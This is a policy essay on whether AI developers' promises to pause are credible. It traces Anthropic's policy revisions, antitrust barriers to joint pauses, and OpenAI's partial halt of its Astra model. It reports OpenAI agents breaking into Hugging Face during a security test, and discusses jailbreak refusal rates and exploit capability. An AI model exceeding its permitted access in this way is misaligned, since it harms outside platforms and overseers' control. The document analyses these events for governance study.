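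In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows, and that Amodei hasn't explained how he would find out that he was wrong about safety. The second objection is more damaging to the promise, because a company won't stop if it can't tell when the condition for stopping has been met.

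Amodei also argues that caution can give a company an advantage over its rivals, through what he calls the "Race to the Top". He wrote that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. In the game, this lowers the reward for continuing. If a company that broke its promise lost enough engineers to its paused rival, it would no longer gain by continuing.

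Amodei is describing his own company's recruitment, and nobody outside can check how often this happens or how much the other companies changed. Zvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of its importance. He also points out that by staying at the frontier to spread good practice, Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei accepts that a leader has more influence over others but also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case against a lone pause, because a developer that paused and fell to second place would keep some of its influence.

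Competition for recruits seems more likely to lead rivals to copy some safety practices than others. A rival can publish a risk report or admit outside testers without falling far behind. Halting training would set it back much further, and to do that it would have to want the recruits very badly.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A competitor-contingent commitment binds a developer only if its rivals are behind it or are taking comparable precautions. It is meant to keep the developer from losing ground by pausing alone. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains three such commitments. The table lists them and, in its third row, adds a case that they leave open.

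| What rivals are doing | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Some have one or soon will, and all of them can make such an argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
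| Some have one or soon will, and at least one cannot make such an argument | No required delay |
| One has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The third row describes the race that people worry about, with a careless rival close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but it hasn't promised to. It has promised to delay when nobody is near enough to overtake it, or when everyone near enough is also being careful. In both situations, it would lose relatively little ground by delaying.

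The first two commitments also apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at double its previous pace, plausibly because of automation. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon would not count unless it also crossed this threshold. Anthropic plans to protect such a model with safeguards at least as strong as its present ones, whatever its rivals do, but Appendix A would not oblige Anthropic to delay if those safeguards proved inadequate.

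If two developers adopt the second commitment word for word, each promises to take strong precautions if it has strong evidence that the other is doing so. Both would keep that promise by pausing together, but also by racing ahead with weak safeguards, since neither would then have the evidence that binds it. A conditional promise can support a pause that has already begun, but it gives neither company a reason to go first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, dismisses an earlier Anthropic pledge that depended on all its competitors slowing down too. It argues that at least one of them would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to act. That prediction goes too far, because rivals could agree to slow down or a government could compel them, but the post is right that a single refusal would release Anthropic from the pledge.

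### Could anyone know that the conditions hold?

Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgment. To know that it is in the lead, it needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model. Competitors' released products are poor evidence, since a developer can keep its strongest model in-house for months. Anthropic would need to know what its rivals are training and how well the training is going, but companies guard that information closely.

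The second scenario requires strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. If there were five, and the evidence on each were independent, Anthropic would have to be about 99 percent sure that each one could make a strong safety argument to be 95 percent sure that all of them could. A single secretive company would keep Anthropic from reaching that confidence.

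A developer's default when evidence is missing matters as much as how often that happens. Anthropic's commitments take effect only on "clear" or "strong" evidence, so without it the company is free to continue. A stricter promise would require the company to delay unless it had clear evidence that a careless rival was about to overtake it. That would be safer for the public but riskier for the company, which might stop because it wrongly assumed it was ahead.

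OpenAI's clause on adjusting to rivals is closer to this second design, because it keeps the company's safeguards in place unless another developer releases a dangerous system with weaker safeguards. Releases are public, so outsiders can check this condition much more easily than a forecast about rivals' unreleased models.

The clause is safer when only one company has it. If several companies had it, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and an even less careful newcomer would allow them all to lower their safeguards again. The whole industry could become less careful this way, even though each company remained more protective than the one it was reacting to.

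### How much ground does a delay cost?

Anthropic's first scenario binds it only while it has a significant lead, so the promise lasts no longer than that lead. Public estimates of the lead are rough and come from people with a stake in them. In October 2026, according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

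If "several months" means four, Anthropic's lead is about 17 weeks. In November, the company announced that it was postponing pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead. A second delay of that length would leave Anthropic about five weeks ahead, and a third delay would put it slightly behind. The result depends heavily on the assumed lead, since six weeks is about 70 percent of two months but only about an eighth of a year.

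This arithmetic assumes that rivals keep the same pace and that the delayed company makes no progress in the meantime. But Amodei said that smaller-scale research at Anthropic was continuing and would make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News. The Mythos delay was different because a company that holds back a finished model gives up sales and attention but can still build on what it has learned. A company may lose its lead in products from one delay and its lead in research from another, so it makes little sense to add the delays together.

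In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. A company can face legal trouble over a false prospectus, so the warning is better evidence than a blog post that Anthropic takes this risk seriously. The company's share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the six-week delay. Shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

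A developer that falls behind can recover. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. That delay was longer than the whole lead in the example above, and Anthropic still became one of the leading developers. But this is one case, from a time when the race involved less money.

Two waiting periods that Amodei proposed in November give a better indication of how rivals affect a developer's promises. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model this way. Fourteen days is about a ninth of a four-month lead, while 60 to 90 days is between half and three-quarters of it.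 Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment and may extend it. For now, it is willing to wait at least four times as long if its rivals must wait too.

### Are rivals free to pause together?

Developers would find it much easier to keep such promises if they could sign an agreement with each other, but US antitrust law treats agreements between competitors with suspicion. A developer may slow its own work, but several that agree to slow down together could face a claim under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, for agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds only partial protection in existing exceptions such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research.

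Good intentions might not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to stop competing. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional body's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. AI developers who said they had to stop competing because the race was dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance with a narrow agreement on particular safeguards, whose effect on competition a court could weigh against its benefits.

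AI companies were worried about antitrust law before anyone proposed a specific pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the companies that working together would attract regulators' attention, and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what antitrust law permits. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, warns that a cautious company may abandon a lawful project for fear of an investigation. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) argued in Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent one.

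OpenAI asked lawmakers in Congress whether AI companies could legally agree to slow down together, according to a Wired report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said publicly in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. These positions are compatible if Lehane was referring to sharing safety information, which carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to build.

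The official replies mostly addressed the easier question. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion, and he worried that the companies wanted barriers against new competitors. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, was more welcoming. He said the government was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, and that any frontier developer that wanted a meeting could have one. None had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October 7, companies had approached both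 Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The existing guidance, from 2014, tells companies that they can usually share technical details of cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this guidance doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing, and a joint pause would consist of such agreements. The article also advises companies to keep their decisions independent. That is sensible for a group that shares warnings about hackers, but the purpose of a joint pause would be to stop developers from deciding independently.

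The companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would object. Congress could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal models. As NDTV Profit describes it, the bill would protect the exchange of warnings, which falls well short of a joint halt in training. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

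The suspicion is reasonable. The Indian Express reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". A pause on terms set by today's leaders could protect their position, and they could use an antitrust exemption for safety talks to discuss prices or release dates. Any exemption would need to be narrow enough to prevent this but still let the companies agree on when to stop.

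Private lawsuits are a further risk, because an assurance from the Justice Department doesn't prevent customers from suing. On September 21, nine days after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Defending the suit costs the companies money even if they win.

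Suppose that, in the friendlier version of the game, pausing together carries an expected legal cost of 0.5, so that a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each developer instead of 3. To pause, A must now think B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, up from one-half. With five rivals, A must think each is at least about 92 percent likely to pause. If the expected legal cost rises above 1, A does better by continuing even if it is certain that everyone else will pause.

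## What is a promise worth if the company can rewrite it?

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise to pause can amend it rather than break it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the fullest record of how this happens, because Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and kept a log of its changes. The log appears at the end of the ninth version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

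### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic said about pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | It would pause scaling or delay deployment if its safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | It kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | No change logged |
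| 3.0 | February 2026 | It promised to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | It remained "free to take measures such as pausing" in any other situation |
| 3.2 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | No change logged |

Under the second series of versions, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if it was well short of the capability thresholds or the company had its level-3 safeguards in place. If a model needed those safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. This left some room to keep working, but the duty did not depend on what rivals did.

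Anthropic ended that duty in February 2026. It split its old requirements into precautions it plans to take whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also began to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that matters to the assessment.

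Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards that later levels would require. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

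The first reason supports clearer thresholds, or a rule that treats a threshold as crossed when there is doubt, which is how Anthropic says it handled doubtful cases. The third reason explains why the old promise had become so burdensome. If nobody could build the required safeguards, Anthropic would have had to pause until someone could. It could have avoided this by defining the later levels leniently enough to comply easily, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

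The new goals can lead to results. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself. If it had missed the deadline, its policy would only have required it to report the failure.

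The April note about pausing did not restore any duty, since any company is free to pause when it likes. Anthropic used this freedom in November, when it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If it had decided otherwise, outsiders would have had no promise to hold it to.

### Moving the threshold

A company can also keep a stop clause but change what triggers it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required level-3 safeguards for any model that could replicate and adapt on its own, which roughly means copying itself to new machines and keeping itself running without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would undergo further tests while Anthropic hurried to prepare stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would no longer be automatic. Anthropic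 explained that it had picked this ability early, while it was still working out which threats mattered, and had since concluded that the ability didn't warrant level-3 safeguards at the threshold first chosen.

Anthropic may simply have been learning. It added a threshold for automated AI research in the same version and one for helping state weapons programmes in version 2.1, so it was creating new reasons to stop as well as removing an old one.

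Other changes in version 2.0 relaxed requirements that Anthropic had missed. In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It also found that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the required sixfold safety margin between the tests and the dangerous ability, and it dropped the margin. It argued that frequent deadlines had led to hurried tests and that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. Both arguments are reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic relaxed these rules because they were mistaken and how far because they were inconvenient.

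Anthropic dropped another promise shortly before it came due. In 2023, it had promised to define level 4 before training its first level-3 model. In March 2025, it withdrew its commitment to have the tests for each new level ready by the time it developed models at the level below, calling the approach needlessly complex. In May, it activated level-3 safeguards for the relevant models.

In version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic made its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons easier to cross in one way and harder in another. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help a team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a weapon comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder than giving significant help.

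The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. In April, Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is usually more demanding because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the results.

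In July, Anthropic also specified that AI doesn't cross the threshold merely by keeping progress from slowing down. Suppose capabilities rise by 10 points this year, as they did last year, but would have risen by only 5 without AI tools. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but this doesn't count under the July wording because total progress hasn't sped up. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. The wording fits the danger of rapid progress better than the danger that people lose track of the research machines are doing, a danger that can grow even if the overall pace stays the same.

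The wording matters because Anthropic was close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after the new wording took effect, had crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures, while the threshold requires 2. With a gap that small, a different baseline could reverse the answer. Zinner also reports that on November 10, even under the new wording, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

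### Loosening the safeguard

A company can make a pause less likely by requiring weaker safeguards, even if it leaves the threshold and its commitment to stop unchanged. Anthropic's level-3 security standard originally excluded only one kind of insider: highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state. On May 14, 2025, shortly before activating level 3 that same month, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised.

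Anthropic argued that the weapons threat behind level 3 involved large numbers of people getting answers from an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is sensible for that threat. But an employee could still steal the model, and anyone who knew only that Anthropic had "activated level 3" wouldn't have known that the level now covered less.

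The February 2026 rewrite went further and dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future levels. Anthropic found specific lists too rigid, so it now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models are safe. A developer can adapt an argument to a threat nobody foresaw, but it is harder for an outsider to judge whether an argument is strong than to check whether a company has installed a listed safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like.

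### OpenAI rewrites its framework as Astra arrives

OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework when it designated Astra its first Critical model. Its November post on managing risk does not replace the framework, so the 2025 version still seems to be in force.

OpenAI announced long in advance that it would revise the framework, so the revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith. The delay is more worrying, because OpenAI is now deciding what a Critical model requires when it already has one to sell. If the next version drops the instruction to halt further development, OpenAI will have removed its strongest promise just after it first applied.

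### Why a promise weakens as it comes due

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best when someone makes it but no longer does when they have to carry it out. For example, a government may announce that it will never rescue people who build on a flood plain, hoping that nobody will build there. If people build anyway and the river rises, the government will want to help them. Anyone who expected this had little reason to believe the announcement.

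A promise to pause has the same weakness. Suppose the trust a developer gains by making one is worth 2 units to it, in recruits, customers and goodwill from officials, and it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will have to pause. Pausing would lose it 5 units, so the expected loss is 1 and the promise is worth making. When a model crosses the threshold, the developer has already had the benefit and faces only the loss. If it would lose 6 in reputation by openly breaking the promise, it pauses. But if it would lose only 4 by amending the promise, it amends. A harsher penalty for breaking the promise wouldn't change that. The developer would pause only if amending also lost it more than 5.

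The developer may do better still by amending its rules early. An amendment probably looks less suspicious before a model has crossed the threshold, so suppose the developer would lose only 2 by amending then, instead of 4 afterward. Waiting has the higher expected loss once the chance of a crossing exceeds one-half. A self-interested developer would therefore tend to rewrite its rules shortly before they applied.

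Some of the revisions fit this pattern. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Under the policy then in force, crossing that threshold would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later. Anthropic was open about the timing, explaining that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

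But a company revising its rules in good faith would make changes at much the same time, since a developer learns most about a dangerous ability as its models approach it. A better test is whether the new rule would still constrain the company if its models reached the threshold tomorrow. The checkpoint for self-replication does fairly well, because Anthropic kept a duty to investigate and prepare, and added a threshold elsewhere. The February 2026 change does worse. Anthropic took on new duties to publish, but it had previously promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and now it had to stop only when doing so would lose it relatively little ground.

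### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, has since joined Anthropic and argued for the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post he published the day the new version took effect, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier texts included a specific warning that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On this view, Anthropic used a freedom it had openly reserved. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky also thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy from the start and prefers goals that a company aspires to.

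The record partly supports this second point. Within a year of publishing its first policy, Anthropic had found a trigger it no longer believed in, a testing schedule that encouraged hurried work and a safety margin it couldn't measure. A company permanently bound to those rules would have put its effort into the wrong precautions. But Anthropic corrected each of these faults in October 2024 while keeping a duty to stop.

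The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He asks to what extent Anthropic broke promises and benefited from people who had acted on them. Karnofsky's reply about the right to revise doesn't fully answer this. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause pledge, or an official who saw less need for a law because of it, gave the company something valuable that they couldn't take back in 2026. Amodei has written that many people joined because of some responsible practice, though he didn't say how many had this one in mind. Mowshowitz also notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments, which limits what Karnofsky can say about how its staff described them at the time.

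Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore any pleas for release. The concession is strong evidence for the critics because Karnofsky defends the change. Anthropic's own words would have encouraged the impression. In 2023, it stressed that it was acting unilaterally, and in version 3.0 it described the previous policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The warning Karnofsky mentions was about amendments, so someone who read only the rule itself would have thought it unconditional.

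In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund likewise say the old policy contained a commitment to pause, and they call the new version the most significant update so far. Their account is compatible with Karnofsky's, because Anthropic made a real commitment but kept the power to cancel it. Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on how clearly it told people about that power. This matters less to anyone deciding whether to rely on the next promise, because Anthropic still has the power to cancel.

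The dispute resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed version 3.0 among several reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. He also objected that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Amodei replied with a list of Anthropic's decisions that included delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these decisions cost the company a lot. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety before revenue. But Anthropic made each decision when the occasion arose, and a rival or government planning around a halt needs to know in advance that it will happen.

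### Who could refuse an amendment?

Odysseus stayed on course because his crew had orders not to untie him, even if he asked. The table shows how far each of the usual safeguards could similarly stop Anthropic from amending its commitments to suit itself.

| Device | Can it block an amendment? | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | Yes | Directors must approve every change |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only indirectly | The company consults the trust, which elects most of the directors |
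| Published change log | No | It shows outsiders what changed |
| Staff reporting | No | Employees can report breaches of the current policy |
| Yearly outside review | No | A third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
| Contract with an outsider | It could | Anthropic's policy does not provide for one |

The chief executive proposes amendments together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. This officer also interprets the policy, approves decisions about models and receives reports of breaches, so the person who would have to enforce an inconvenient rule can also propose changing it. The board must approve amendments, as it did with version 3.0. It could refuse, but directors are responsible for the business as well as for safety, and they would have to stand up to the chief executive when a pause was most expensive.

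The trust can only advise on amendments. Since April 2026, it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewer. Its main power is to elect a majority of the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which draws on the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing. If directors accepted a bad amendment, the trust could elect others, but by then the amendment might already have freed the company to train the model in question. The threat of losing their seats might make directors more careful.

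Even this power is limited, because Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The arrangement protects the policy against outside investors who want faster growth, but much less against the founders if they decide that a pause costs too much.

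The change log makes revisions hard to hide. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for several versions, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. But some log entries are less thorough than others. The entry for version 3.4 explains five changes in detail, while the entry for version 3.0, which removed the duty to pause, is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate post. Anthropic may also publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so critics have no guaranteed chance to object beforehand.

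Employees can report a breach anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and to update the board on reports every quarter. It also promises that no non-disparagement agreement will stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These rules would help expose a company that quietly ignored its own policy. They don't help much against an amendment, because once Anthropic has removed a requirement, disregarding it is no longer a breach that employees can report. Staff could still protest or resign, but fewer of them may now see the full evidence. Since July, Anthropic has had to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Before that, it shared them with everyone who had regular clearance.

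A notice period would be a stronger check. If amendments took effect only six months after publication, a developer that crossed a threshold would stay bound by its old promise for longer than a four-month lead would last. But the developer could amend the notice period too, unless someone outside the company held it to the original terms.

A contract could give an outsider that power. A developer might agree to pay a foundation several billion dollars if it trained a more capable model without specified safeguards, and to change the terms only with the foundation's consent. Rewriting its own policy would not release it from the contract. The payment would have to exceed the cost of pausing, and the foundation would have to be able to see what the company was training. The two sides would also have to define the threshold precisely enough for a court to apply, which Anthropic has found difficult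 even for its own use. The choice of partner also matters, because an investor or cloud provider that profits from the training could waive the penalty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer checks major contracts for consistency with its policy, but this only ties the contracts to a policy that Anthropic can still change. A law that punished developers for breaching their own frameworks would have the same gap if they could amend those frameworks first.

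## What did developers do when they reached their thresholds?

When models first came close to the thresholds in 2025, developers added safeguards and released the models. Their frameworks allowed this because the applicable rules required certain protections before release, and a company that had them ready did not have to stop.

Anthropic switched on its level-3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025, on the day it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could. OpenAI took a similar approach to biology in June 2025, announcing stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security as its models approached the High threshold, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It released its first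 model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026, again with added safeguards.

These cases are weak evidence about whether a company would halt. By their own accounts, neither company had a dangerous model without safeguards to apply to it. A developer also has some control over whether it ends up in that position, since it decides when to test a model and when to announce the result.

OpenAI did delay one model for safety reasons that summer, but no threshold required it to. On July 11, 2025, Sam Altman postponed the company's open-weight model indefinitely, after an earlier delay of a month. According to Liberal.gr's Greek report *OpenAI*, he said that the company needed time for more safety tests and that nobody could recall the weights once they were out. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. OpenAI released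 its model 25 days later.

### Astra, day by day

OpenAI was already slowing its research when Astra neared the Critical threshold. In July 2026, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work separately and let some of it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. In the first week of August, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

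On the night of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

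On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Meanwhile, it was running smaller-scale training to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new security standard, but a "significant number" of workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to safer systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

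OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On September 1, it designated Astra a Critical model and declared the safeguards good enough for release. It began giving selected customers access on September 3, which was 27 days after its first public warning.

### Was this the halt that OpenAI had promised?

The Preparedness Framework instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the Astra workloads that did not meet the new security controls, so parts of the model's development continued throughout.

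The rule may have had little to do with the two-week pause. On August 18, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. But it later wrote that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its training systems more secure. If the pause began within a few days of July 20, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it was nearly over by the time OpenAI issued its warning about Astra.

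The large run is a better candidate, since OpenAI held it back for longer and it was meant for future versions of Astra. But OpenAI restarted it four days before designating Astra as Critical, so it never held back its largest training run while calling the model Critical. The company can fairly reply that it acted on suspicion alone and had the new safeguards in place by the time the suspicion was confirmed, which is how a cautious developer should treat an uncertain threshold. But this also means that OpenAI has never had to apply its strongest promise to a model that had definitely triggered it and lacked safeguards OpenAI considered adequate.

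Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how one reads the framework. On the most literal reading, OpenAI only had to write down the safeguards it needed, and it published a list on August 7. It could then have ended the halt on the day it began, and everything it did after that went beyond the requirement. On a stricter reading, all of Astra's development should have stopped until the safeguards were working. Journalists also read the rule differently. Axios reported that it required OpenAI to slow Astra's development, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that it had committed OpenAI to a pause.

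The narrower approach allowed OpenAI to keep studying how Astra behaved and testing its safeguards, which a complete stop would have prevented. But a halt that ends for one workload at a time has no clear end date, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much of Astra's development was stopped on any given day.

### What evidence ended the halt?

OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control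 of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

The evidence that OpenAI had contained the danger was more mixed. In tests of whether people could misuse Astra, it refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring, so the refusal rate alone does not show whether the safeguards were sufficient.

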